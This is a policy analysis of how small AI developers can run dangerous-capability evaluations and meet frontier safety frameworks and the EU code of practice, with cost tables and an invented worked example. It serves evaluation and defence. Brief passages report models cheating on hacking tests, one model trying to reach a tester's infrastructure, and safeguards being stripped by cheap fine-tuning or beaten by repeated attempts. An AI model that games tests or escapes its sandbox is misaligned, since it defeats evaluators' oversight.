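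A named person or team is responsible for this process. They publish the scores with every model release, and every three to six months they give an outside auditor the scores and the forecasts. If a model reaches a threshold, they tell the chief executive, the auditor and the whole company that the Frontier Measures apply immediately. Telling all the staff takes little effort and makes the result much harder for an executive to hide. The company can change a threshold, but a committee must approve the change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company must publish it with a changelog.

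Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to run a full capability evaluation on it, repeat the evaluation at least every six months, and run it again for any model with four times the effective compute. Before training a more capable model, the company must write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next model will not become dangerous without the necessary protections), and a third party must approve it. The company can't deploy a model until it has confirmed that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it can't confirm this within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it must stop further frontier development.

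This is a big increase in work for a company that until then was running only a handful of public benchmarks. METR makes it easier by accepting that a developer can "sometimes" show that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general ability with that of a model someone else has already evaluated. A small company that just crosses a threshold would probably try this argument first.

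### Magic's single trigger

Magic's policy uses a single test. The trigger is 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, according to the text that METR reproduces. Once a model exceeds that score, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before developing its models much further or releasing them.

The figure was close to the frontier when Magic chose it, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on problems from the spring of 2024. A coding score is also a sensible early warning for a coding company, because it measures the ability Magic is trying hardest to improve. But the policy relies on the same score for every danger it covers, including biological weapons. A model that became very good at biology but remained mediocre at code would not reach Magic's threshold. METR's template would detect such a model, but it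 requires running a few more benchmarks.

By 2026 the 50% figure was out of date. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 87.7% on a later version of LiveCodeBench for MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion parameters for each token. The two versions contain different problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the different problems can't explain such a large gap.

Magic has probably passed its own trigger as well. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that solved more than 90% of the problems in AIME 2026, a hard mathematics contest, after a short period of extra training. Such a model would be unlikely to score below 50% on LiveCodeBench once Magic had trained it for code. The post includes neither a LiveCodeBench score nor any dangerous-capability results. Magic had not released the model as of September, and says it will publish an updated policy covering when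 it may deploy models and what safety it requires during training. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the promise to halt has taken effect. They would be able to tell if Magic had also promised to post the trigger score after every major training run.

### The code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer qualifies for lighter duties by comparing its model with an accepted "safe reference model" rather than a fixed score. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, calls this a broad clause that helps keep the code focused on frontier models.

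A developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for cyberattacks and fail for biological weapons. It also compares single versions of models, so a later version needs a new comparison. The full conditions are in the text that Zacherl reproduces. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three:

1. It was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
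2. The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
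2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks. These must cover both general ability and the specific risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase if it doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, for instance weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

If the developer is uncertain about any of this, including about the reference model itself, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

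If a model qualifies for a risk, the developer doesn't have to use independent external evaluators for that risk before release or give such evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report and the public summary. These exemptions help because external evaluators are expensive and hard to find, but the developer still has to do most of the internal work, including assessing the risks itself and showing the AI Office that the comparison is justified.

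The visibility condition is the hardest for a newcomer. Under the code, a developer is presumed to have visibility if it built the reference model itself, or if it has all the information it would need to carry out the full risk assessment on that model, including the parameters. OpenAI can compare a new model with one of its earlier models. A startup with no earlier model can't see the parameters of GPT-6 or Claude, or test versions of them that have no safeguards. It could try to argue that it knows enough in some other way, but it would need a large safety margin to make up for what it doesn't know.

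The remaining option is an open-weight model. One released before July 2025 can qualify without an assessment, provided nobody has good reason to think it dangerous. A later one qualifies only if it has been through the code's full process. The strongest open-weight models may never meet that condition, because they come from Chinese developers, none of which has signed the code. A weak recent model may not meet it either, because a developer below the systemic-risk tier has no reason to send the AI Office a Model Report. Model Reports are also mostly confidential, so a startup may be unable to find out which models are eligible. The AI Office could easily solve this by publishing a list.

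A company that adapts an open-weight model can make the comparison more easily, because it already has the weights of the original model, which is the obvious reference. But the comparison works only if the adaptation has left the relevant scores roughly unchanged, and many companies adapt a model in order to raise those scores.

If a reference model loses its status, every developer that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it had skipped. The choice of reference is therefore a business risk, because a discovery about another company's model could force a startup to hire external evaluators at short notice.

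### A worked example

Tarn AI and all its scores are invented. The lab has 40 staff and has trained a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, mostly text in European languages with little mathematics or code. Training took 6 × (120 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so EU law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Tarn has adopted METR's template and signed the code's safety chapter. For the code's comparison, it picks Model R, an open-weight model released in the EU in March 2025 with detailed documentation.

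| Test | Tarn's threshold | Tarn's model | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80% | 78% | 84% |
| SimpleQA | 30% | 26% | 31% |
| MATH | 65% | 52% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 44% | 52% |
| BioLP-Bench | 15% | **18%** | 21% |
| eyeballvul (F1) | 10% | **8%** | 5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40% | 24% | 30% |

Under the template, Tarn's model is below seven thresholds and above one. Exceeding one is enough to start the Frontier Measures, even though the model is still slightly worse than GPT-4o at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Tarn knew before the main run that the model would probably exceed this threshold. Two smaller models, trained with 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, had scored 9% and 13% on BioLP-Bench, a gain of 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, a model would reach the 15% threshold at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

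Tarn now applies the code's test. Its model scores below Model R on every general benchmark and on both biology tests. If Tarn foresees no new route to harm, it has a good case that the model is similarly safe for biological risk. But the model scores higher than Model R at finding software flaws, at 8% against 5%. Tarn must either persuade the AI Office that this difference is too minor to matter or bring in external evaluators for cyber risk.

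Tarn crosses the template's biology threshold but not its hacking threshold, and the results are reversed under the code. The template's figures date from 2024 and are fixed, whereas the code's standard depends on which eligible model Tarn chose. A developer has an incentive to choose the most capable eligible model.

A real company would have more to do. The code requires up-to-date benchmarks, and several of those in the table are old. It also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, none of which the template's tests measure directly.

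Suppose researchers show a year later that Model R, connected to the right software, can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. Model R could no longer serve as a reference, and Tarn would have six months to replace it or run the evaluations it skipped. Tarn might have to revise its Model Report sooner, because the code requires an update within a reasonable time when events undermine the case for a model's safety.

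### Behind the frontier, but for how long?

Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do. Tarn's model is weak by the standards of 2026, and Tarn, like many small developers, could truthfully describe it as "well behind the frontier", but that only compares it with other companies' models. If the leading labs reach a dangerous ability at time *T*, a developer that trails them by *L* months still reaches it at about *T* + *L*.

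A developer can be far behind its competitors and still be well over its own threshold. OpenAI's models were close to helping novices with biological threats in early 2025, so a developer a year behind them would have reached that level in early 2026. Similarly, a model a year behind the frontier in December 2026 matches the frontier of December 2025, which is almost two years past the early-2024 level in METR's template.

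Most estimates of the lag compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when any closed model first reached it. By that method, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its score of 51 matched GPT-5.4's. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so a lag of a few months can still mean a sizeable difference in ability.

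Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. The gap is wider in hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that trailing developers do better on tests they can see.

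Few small developers train models as good as the best open-weight ones, so a company that trains its own from scratch is probably further behind than any of these figures. A company that adapts one of the best open-weight models starts with roughly the same lag as the original. In either case, the lag can shrink suddenly.

Magic, for example, says it is probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models. In September 2026 it reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, at predicting text that neither model should have seen. Magic's training run used about a fiftieth as much compute as DeepSeek's and cost roughly $500,000. Magic estimated that its methods had become about 500 times more efficient since late 2024.

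A gain like that invalidates any scaling-law forecast made before it. If Magic had calculated in 2024 that it would need 10^26 FLOP to reach some threshold, it would need only about 2 × 10^23 with its new methods. METR assumes in its forecasts that a company keeps training in much the same way. Such forecasts are worth making, but a company should redo them whenever it changes its methods, and should still test the finished model.

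All the training runs Magic lists used less than 10^25 FLOP, so the EU would not presume that any of these models carries systemic risk. For a developer like Magic, test scores give a much better warning of danger than compute does.

Distillation can shorten the lag too, and a developer's own earlier, smaller runs may not reveal the abilities it adds. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, covers distilled models if their capabilities increase unexpectedly. A small developer could adopt the simpler rule of repeating every cheap test after any training on another company's model. A ban on distillation would not keep small developers behind. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling any third party's model, and Magic says it uses no distillation when training its base models to solve problems.

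### When the scores themselves mislead

A cheap test stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that most competent models score near the top and its scores no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models on eight biology tests. The best models now beat human experts on several of them, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the text questions of a difficult virology test.

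Saturation causes different errors in a tripwire and a comparison. If Tarn uses a fixed threshold on a saturated test as its tripwire, its model will exceed the threshold and Tarn will do more testing than necessary, which wastes money but is the safer mistake. In the comparison used under the code, two models could both score 97% and look equally safe although one is far more capable. This is presumably why the code calls for up-to-date benchmarks, and a small developer shouldn't assume that the tests in METR's template still qualify.

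A benchmark is contaminated when its questions were in a model's training data. The model may have memorized the answers and score higher than it should. If the developer's own model is affected, it reaches the tripwire too early. If the reference model is affected, it looks more capable than it is, and a more dangerous new model can seem only equally capable. A developer can search its own training data for test questions, but usually not another developer's. Magic found signs of contamination on AIME in some third-party models, so it compared models on 400 private problems instead.

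Private tests help, but they take effort to make. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of laboratory procedures, built because an existing test, ProtocolQA, draws on well-known published ones. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used, altered any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about each. Twelve other experts took the test to provide a human baseline. None of OpenAI's models reached 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A small company couldn't easily do this alone, but several could share the cost of one private test.

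The most worrying error is a score that is too low, because then the tripwire doesn't go off. This can happen when people find better ways to use a model after its release. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system that plans and carries out biology procedures. It scored 77% on a set of questions about scientific literature, while four general models without such a system scored between 39% and 50%. These scores aren't a clean comparison of one model with and without help, but on a separate test of laboratory procedures, models from every family did better with tools than without them.

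OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. METR's template requires fresh evaluations every six months once the Frontier Measures apply, but before that it mainly requires tests during development and before deployment. This leaves a gap, because a model could be below every threshold on release day and above one a year later without anyone being obliged to check. Microsoft's six-monthly screening would be easy to add. For an open-weight model, the developer should also set lower thresholds from the start, since it can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly.

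### Fixing the line to a skill instead of a year

An early-2024 threshold has the major advantage of being fixed, but in late 2026 nearly any new general-purpose model worth selling will exceed the general part of it. The low-effort stage then saves little work, because almost every company has to go beyond it. Raising the threshold to the frontier of 2025 or 2026 would be safe only if models at that level were safe, and by early 2025 OpenAI was no longer confident that its own were.

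It is better to keep thresholds on benchmarks that still distinguish between models, and BioLP-Bench seems to be one. Meta tested four open-weight models on it, and they scored from 12.5% to 25.0%. Three scored below GPT-4o's 20%, although all three are newer. Meta may have graded the answers differently from whoever tested GPT-4o, so a company should run a reference model itself before relying on such comparisons.

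*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a more systematic version of this idea. It would replace loosely defined thresholds with "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. Each skill would serve as an early warning of a severe capability. Standards bodies would agree on the list, so that developers could adopt it by reference and outsiders could compare companies. A small developer would benefit more than most, since it wouldn't have to work out for itself how its model might cause a catastrophe.

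The list of necessary skills mostly doesn't exist. Pistillo offers only an illustrative sketch for scheming (an AI system secretly working against its developers), and international standards usually take years to develop. The argument also depends on the skill being necessary, and a novice who can't troubleshoot an experiment alone could get help from a friend or a second model. Still, thresholds based on skills stay meaningful as frontier models improve, unlike thresholds based on the calendar.

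### If equally capable models are already available

Small developers can reasonably object that a model may exceed an absolute threshold and still add little danger. If anyone can already download three equally capable models, an attacker gains almost nothing from a fourth. Withholding the model, or paying for months of tests, would then cost the company a lot without making anyone safer.

Meta used this argument to justify releasing Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, a size that a small company could train. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM with three capable models that were already free to download.

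| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Hack The Box: machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private software-exploit challenges solved, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 25.0% |

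In the hacking challenges, Meta gave each model ten attempts and counted a success if any attempt worked. It concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk that existing open models already posed. On BioLP-Bench, CWM beat two of the three open models it was compared with, but an attacker would use the strongest model available, and on every test at least one of the three matched or beat CWM.

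Meta didn't retrain any of the models in the comparison to remove their safeguards or improve their harmful abilities, because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in language models. It accepts that this would be a valuable test and says it intends to try it in future. The omission matters for open weights because two models that look alike as released might differ once someone has fine-tuned both to remove their safety training. The earlier experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that this can be done for less than a dollar.

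The code applies the same reasoning to security. It exempts a model from the rules on theft if a more capable model is free to download, which is sensible because a thief could take the free one instead. But if the AI Office takes "more capable" to mean more capable overall, a model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at biology could be exempt.

The argument is often right for one company making one decision, but when every company uses it, small increases in capability can add up. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this as "risk creep." Suppose the best available model scores 20% on BioLP-Bench, and each new release is allowed to score 2 percentage points higher than the last because the difference seems negligible. After ten releases, the best model scores 40%, above the average human expert, even though each company could point to a similar model already on the market. The code's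 allowance for minor increases permits something like this, because a model that has completed the full process can become the reference for the next one.

Some frameworks make a developer's obligations depend on what other developers do. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, in the wording METR quotes. Once two companies have models that could enable the same catastrophe, neither model does so uniquely, and a rule meant to stop development might never apply to either. Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If those developers use the same standard, none of them has a reason to improve first.

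A small developer can use the argument without adding to this problem if it accepts some limits. It should name the comparison models, confirm that anyone can still download them, and report results for each dangerous ability instead of relying on an overall score. For an open-weight release, it should fine-tune both its own model and the strongest comparison model before testing them. It also needs a fixed ceiling, such as the average expert's 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, above which the existence of similar models no longer counts as a reason to release. The comparison can spare the company some expensive tests below that ceiling, but above it the company would need direct evidence that its model is safe, even if competitors have already released theirs.

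## Testing for dangerous capabilities without a large evaluation team

A developer can test for dangerous capabilities by asking a model questions with known answers, setting it tasks on a computer, having experts probe it, or running a trial in which people attempt a difficult task with and without its help. A set of questions may cost a few hundred dollars to run, while a laboratory trial takes months. The cheaper methods can show that a model lacks a necessary skill. Only a trial measures whether the model helps people, and its results can still be inconclusive.

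### Question sets

A multiple-choice or short-answer benchmark needs little more than the questions and a program to mark the answers. In 2022, running one commercial model through HELM, a Stanford suite of 42 test scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Researchers later cut the computing HELM needs by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group shortened MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate a model's full score with an error of about 2%.

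A shortened test is good enough for a model that scores far below its threshold. But if the threshold is 80% and the model scores 79%, the company should run the full test. It should also limit how often it tests during training, because testing every saved version of a small model can cost more than training it.

A low score on a good question set is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, provided it didn't refuse to answer. But someone could add the knowledge by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to a search tool.

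As with BioLP-Bench, a high score is weaker evidence than a low one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on chemistry and biology questions. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience score 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Frontier models now score far higher in biology, but AISI cautions that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in a laboratory as a trained researcher.

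### Agent tasks

An agent test gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server, and a program checks whether it succeeded. To run one, the company needs an isolated environment, a scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) and an engineer to read the logs. The hacking figures below come from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, and the rest come from Hugging Face.

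| Test | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | One attempt at one task, with a limit of 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | One pass through seven tasks | $140 to $840 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software) | One agent on 50 problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning) | One attempt at each of 75 competitions | About $5,500 |
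| PaperBench (research) | One attempt to replicate each of 20 papers | About $9,500 |

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. More expensive tests aren't necessarily better. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, one agent scored 28.5% at a cost of $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. A small company may gain more from improving its scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent, than from spending more on tests.

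It also has to allow several attempts at each task. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In safety testing, a company should count a task as solved if any attempt solved it. A business customer wants an agent that works every time, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

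Similar arithmetic puts an upper limit on a model's true success rate when it fails every attempt at a task. After *n* failures in *n* attempts, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is 45% after five failures and 5% after sixty. Sixty attempts would cost $600 at AISI's average price, which a small company could afford for the few tasks closest to real harm.

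Someone must also read the logs, because scores can be too high or too low. Cheating can inflate them, and every model in one AISI analysis sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, so the isolated environment has to be secure. Faulty tools can lower scores. According to Hugging Face, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

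### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model or make it misbehave. They need enough time to learn how the model behaves, and a version of it with as few safeguards as possible. The EU's code of practice gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most model evaluations. Two specialists working that long would cost $48,000 at an assumed $1,200 a day each, roughly half of what The Future Society allowed for external evaluations of a 10^24 FLOP model.

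An expert testing a model can follow up on a partly correct answer or notice a danger that no benchmark covers. If a biologist gets usable help from the model with a dangerous step, the company has a clear reason to investigate, but a biologist who finds nothing has ruled out only the approaches they tried.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. A red team that asks each question only once will miss many ways past the safeguards.

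### Trials with novices

Many biological thresholds depend on whether a model helps a novice do something they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet, then had them attempt five tasks that together represent a way of producing viruses from genetic material. It ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

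*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported that, among 153 participants, 5.2% of those with language models completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the researchers notes in a post published by METR (2026). A high benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee that a novice using the model will succeed in the laboratory.

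But the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that the models doubled a novice's chance of finishing. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

The trial discussed in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* would have taken about 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is about $480,000 before staff and equipment. The post argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially to run operations, rather than money. Because such studies take too long for commercial release schedules, it recommends a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check what benchmark scores mean. A small developer could contribute to a shared trial but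 couldn't realistically run one for each release.

A computer-based trial is easier than a laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 novices from non-scientific backgrounds for written questions and 47 with scientific backgrounds for programming and agent tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. It found that language models helped substantially compared with the internet alone. The laboratory trial may have had a different result because it also required practical skill. A model that gives novices no advantage at a computer is unlikely to help them much in a laboratory, so a computer-based trial can screen out weak models.

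A company can also compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning models. METR randomly assigned them Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6. This was only a pilot, but a small developer could use the same design to compare its own model with a reference model. With 20 participants, this would take 160 hours of their time.

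### How weak elicitation makes a model look safe

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it a bad prompt, poor tools or too little time. An attacker can fix the tester's mistakes, so poor elicitation tends to make a model look safer than it is. Companies that spend little on testing are especially likely to underestimate a model in this way.

The number of tokens an agent may use before the test stops it can greatly affect the results. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in hacking tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

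AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. If a company had set its threshold at 20%, this model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. A company that stopped testing at 2 million would record 5% and wrongly conclude that the model was well below the threshold.

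Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. They don't help on every test. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, every model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, levelled off within the usual token budget. For biology questions, better prompts and fine-tuning may matter more than extra tokens.

A small team can check whether its token budget is large enough by running each task once at a high limit and recording how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. This also gives the score at every lower limit. If the score is still rising near the highest limit, the model's true ability is probably higher than measured. The team should also try several prompts and scaffolds, and test a version trained not to refuse, since a refusal doesn't show that a model is incapable.

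The code sets a higher standard for signatories with systemic-risk models. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art. According to the text that Zacherl reproduces, it must also match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools the model is likely to have when it is used. If the model is open-weight, those attackers can fine-tune it themselves.

### What a small developer can borrow

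Inspect, AISI's free, open-source test software, runs both question sets and agent tasks. Developers can download ready-made versions of many public benchmarks for it. A company that uses Inspect can spend its engineers' time on elicitation instead of building a test system. Every Eval Ever, a project described by Hugging Face, converts results from Inspect and similar programs into a shared format so one group can reuse another's detailed results.

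A company that modifies someone else's model can also start from the original developer's results. It should then run the same tests on both versions with identical settings, because many setup mistakes will affect both scores and the difference will still be informative. It should include subjects outside its own training data. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

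Some outside evaluators don't charge a fee. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, using API access, a questionnaire and an interview with researchers. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A small company could offer similar access for a few days of staff time, and the results would be more credible if it gave up the right to edit the summary. Finding an available evaluator may be harder, because nonprofits and government institutes have good reason to concentrate on the most capable models.

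Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. In 2026, AISI ran its hacking evaluations on leading open and closed models, including Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Neither of these Chinese companies had published a safety framework by early that year. Their two models had the lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The comparison measures the models' hacking ability, but not whether they are safe to release.

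Both companies are much smaller than Google, but their models are close enough to the frontier to interest a government. Few outside tests of less prominent developers' models seem to have been published. If such a developer keeps its weights private, outsiders can't test the model thoroughly unless the developer gives them access.

### What the code requires of evaluators

Under the code, an evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate, three years of work in the field, or having designed a widely used test. A 50-person AI company probably employs people with the technical skill, but it may have nobody who knows virology. The code allows teams to combine expertise, so the company could hire a part-time specialist to work with its engineers.

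The team must have enough computing power, engineering support and access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.

Signatories must also appoint independent external evaluators, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The evaluators need proper information security and experience in both model testing and the relevant risk. They can't depend on the developer financially. A fee for one project presumably doesn't count as dependence, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from the developer might not qualify. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test inputs and outputs.

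The code exempts a developer that searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Its example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The code doesn't specify whether an evaluator the company can't afford counts as unavailable. An SME or SMC should ask the AI Office for help before relying on the exemption, and keep a record of the reply.

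Finding an evaluator in 20 working days and then testing for another 20 takes eight weeks. A small company that starts looking only after its model is finished may have to delay the release.

### Is adequate testing becoming too expensive?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

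Longer tasks cost more to run. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with the time a human would take to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person 27 times as long therefore needs roughly 10 to 27 times as many tokens.

Building the tests is an even bigger problem. Evaluators estimate a task's difficulty by timing skilled people on it. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks, at 27 hours per task, would require 2,700 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work. Even AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of its narrow hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

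Models can't yet do much of the work of designing evaluations. METR asked them to invent new ones, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The measurements also become less certain as models reach the limit of existing tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely changes.

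A small developer whose models are well behind the frontier doesn't need to measure the limits of the best models. If its models follow the same trend with a lag of *L* months, their task length is about 27 / 2^(*L*/3.6) hours. A lag of 12 months gives 2.7 hours, and a lag of four months gives 12.5. The developer with the longer lag can use shorter tasks that other people have already built and checked. A developer that adapts the best open-weight models needs almost the same tests as a frontier lab, whatever its size.

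Most small developers can probably afford to run adequate tests, but not to develop their own. They depend on institutes and larger labs to share the harder tests, and many of the best are private. Publishing every test would allow models to be trained on the answers, so AISI or the AI Office would help more by offering to run private tests on small companies' models.

### An illustrative programme for a company of 50

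The following example budget is for a company that trains a general-purpose language model well behind the frontier and below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It assumes that staff cost $3,500 per person per week and outside experts cost $1,200 a day.

| Work before a major release | Computing | Company staff | Outside experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets on general ability, biology, chemistry and hacking | $500 | 1 week | None | $4,000 |
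| 40 hacking tasks, five attempts each | $2,000 | 3 weeks | None | $12,500 |
| Two passes through RE-Bench | $1,700 | 1 week | None | $5,200 |
| Elicitation, including a version trained not to refuse | $1,000 | 2 weeks | None | $8,000 |
| Red-teaming by a biologist and a security specialist | None | None | 20 days | $24,000 |
| Outside review of the methods and logs | None | None | 5 days | $6,000 |
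| Writing up and publishing the results | None | 1 week | None | $3,500 |
| **Total** | **$5,200** | **8 weeks** | **25 days** | **$63,200** |

Repeating the automated tests six months later, with any new elicitation methods, would take about three weeks and cost another $14,700. For one major release a year, the programme would cost about $78,000, less than 1% of this company's payroll. Computing makes up about 12% of that, so cheaper chips would not reduce the total much.

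The company should run the automated tests first. If the model exceeds a threshold, the company should put the red-teaming money towards a fuller external evaluation, which will cost more than this budget allows. The programme wouldn't satisfy the code for a systemic-risk model, because it gives the outside experts too little time.

If the company can't afford everything, it should usually drop RE-Bench before the biologist. A general language model well behind the frontier is unlikely to automate AI research, but its biology knowledge may be better than its makers realise. A company that builds coding agents should keep RE-Bench and save money elsewhere.

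## Affordable safeguards, security and incident response

If tests show that a model could be dangerous, the developer has to withhold it or make it harder to misuse. The protections available depend more on how the company distributes the model than on the company's size. A company that serves a model through its own systems sees every request and can change its safeguards at any time, but it can do neither for copies that others run from published weights.

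### Protecting a hosted model

The most basic safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It is part of ordinary fine-tuning and adds little expense, but not every developer does it well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking without resistance.

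Better-protected models also fail against persistent attackers. As noted earlier, sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time with ten attempts, which allows a rough estimate of how much account controls help. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, each has a 6.7% chance of success (1 − 0.5^(1/10)). An attacker who loses their account after three attempts would then succeed only 19% of the time. Account controls help this much only if the company notices the failed attempts and the attacker can't open another account.

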